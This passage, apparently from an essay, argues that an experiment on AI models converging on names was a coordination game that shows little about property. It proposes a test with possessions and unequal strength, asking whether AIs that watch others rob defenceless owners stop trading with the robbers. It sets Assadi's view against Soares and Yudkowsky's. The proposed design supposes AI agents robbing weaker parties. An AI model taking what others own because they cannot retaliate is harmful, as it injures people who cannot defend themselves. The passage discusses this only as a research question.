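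This shows very little about property, because the models were playing a version of the driving game. No model held anything that another could take, and none was stronger than the rest. A model lost nothing by switching names once its partners had switched, whereas an owner who gives way to a thief loses his property.

A more relevant experiment would give AIs possessions and unequal strength, and include some owners who could not retaliate. Researchers could then see whether AIs that watched others rob the defenceless owners became less willing to trade with the robbers. Assadi's argument implies that they would, while Soares and Yudkowsky's implies that they would trade as willingly as before.
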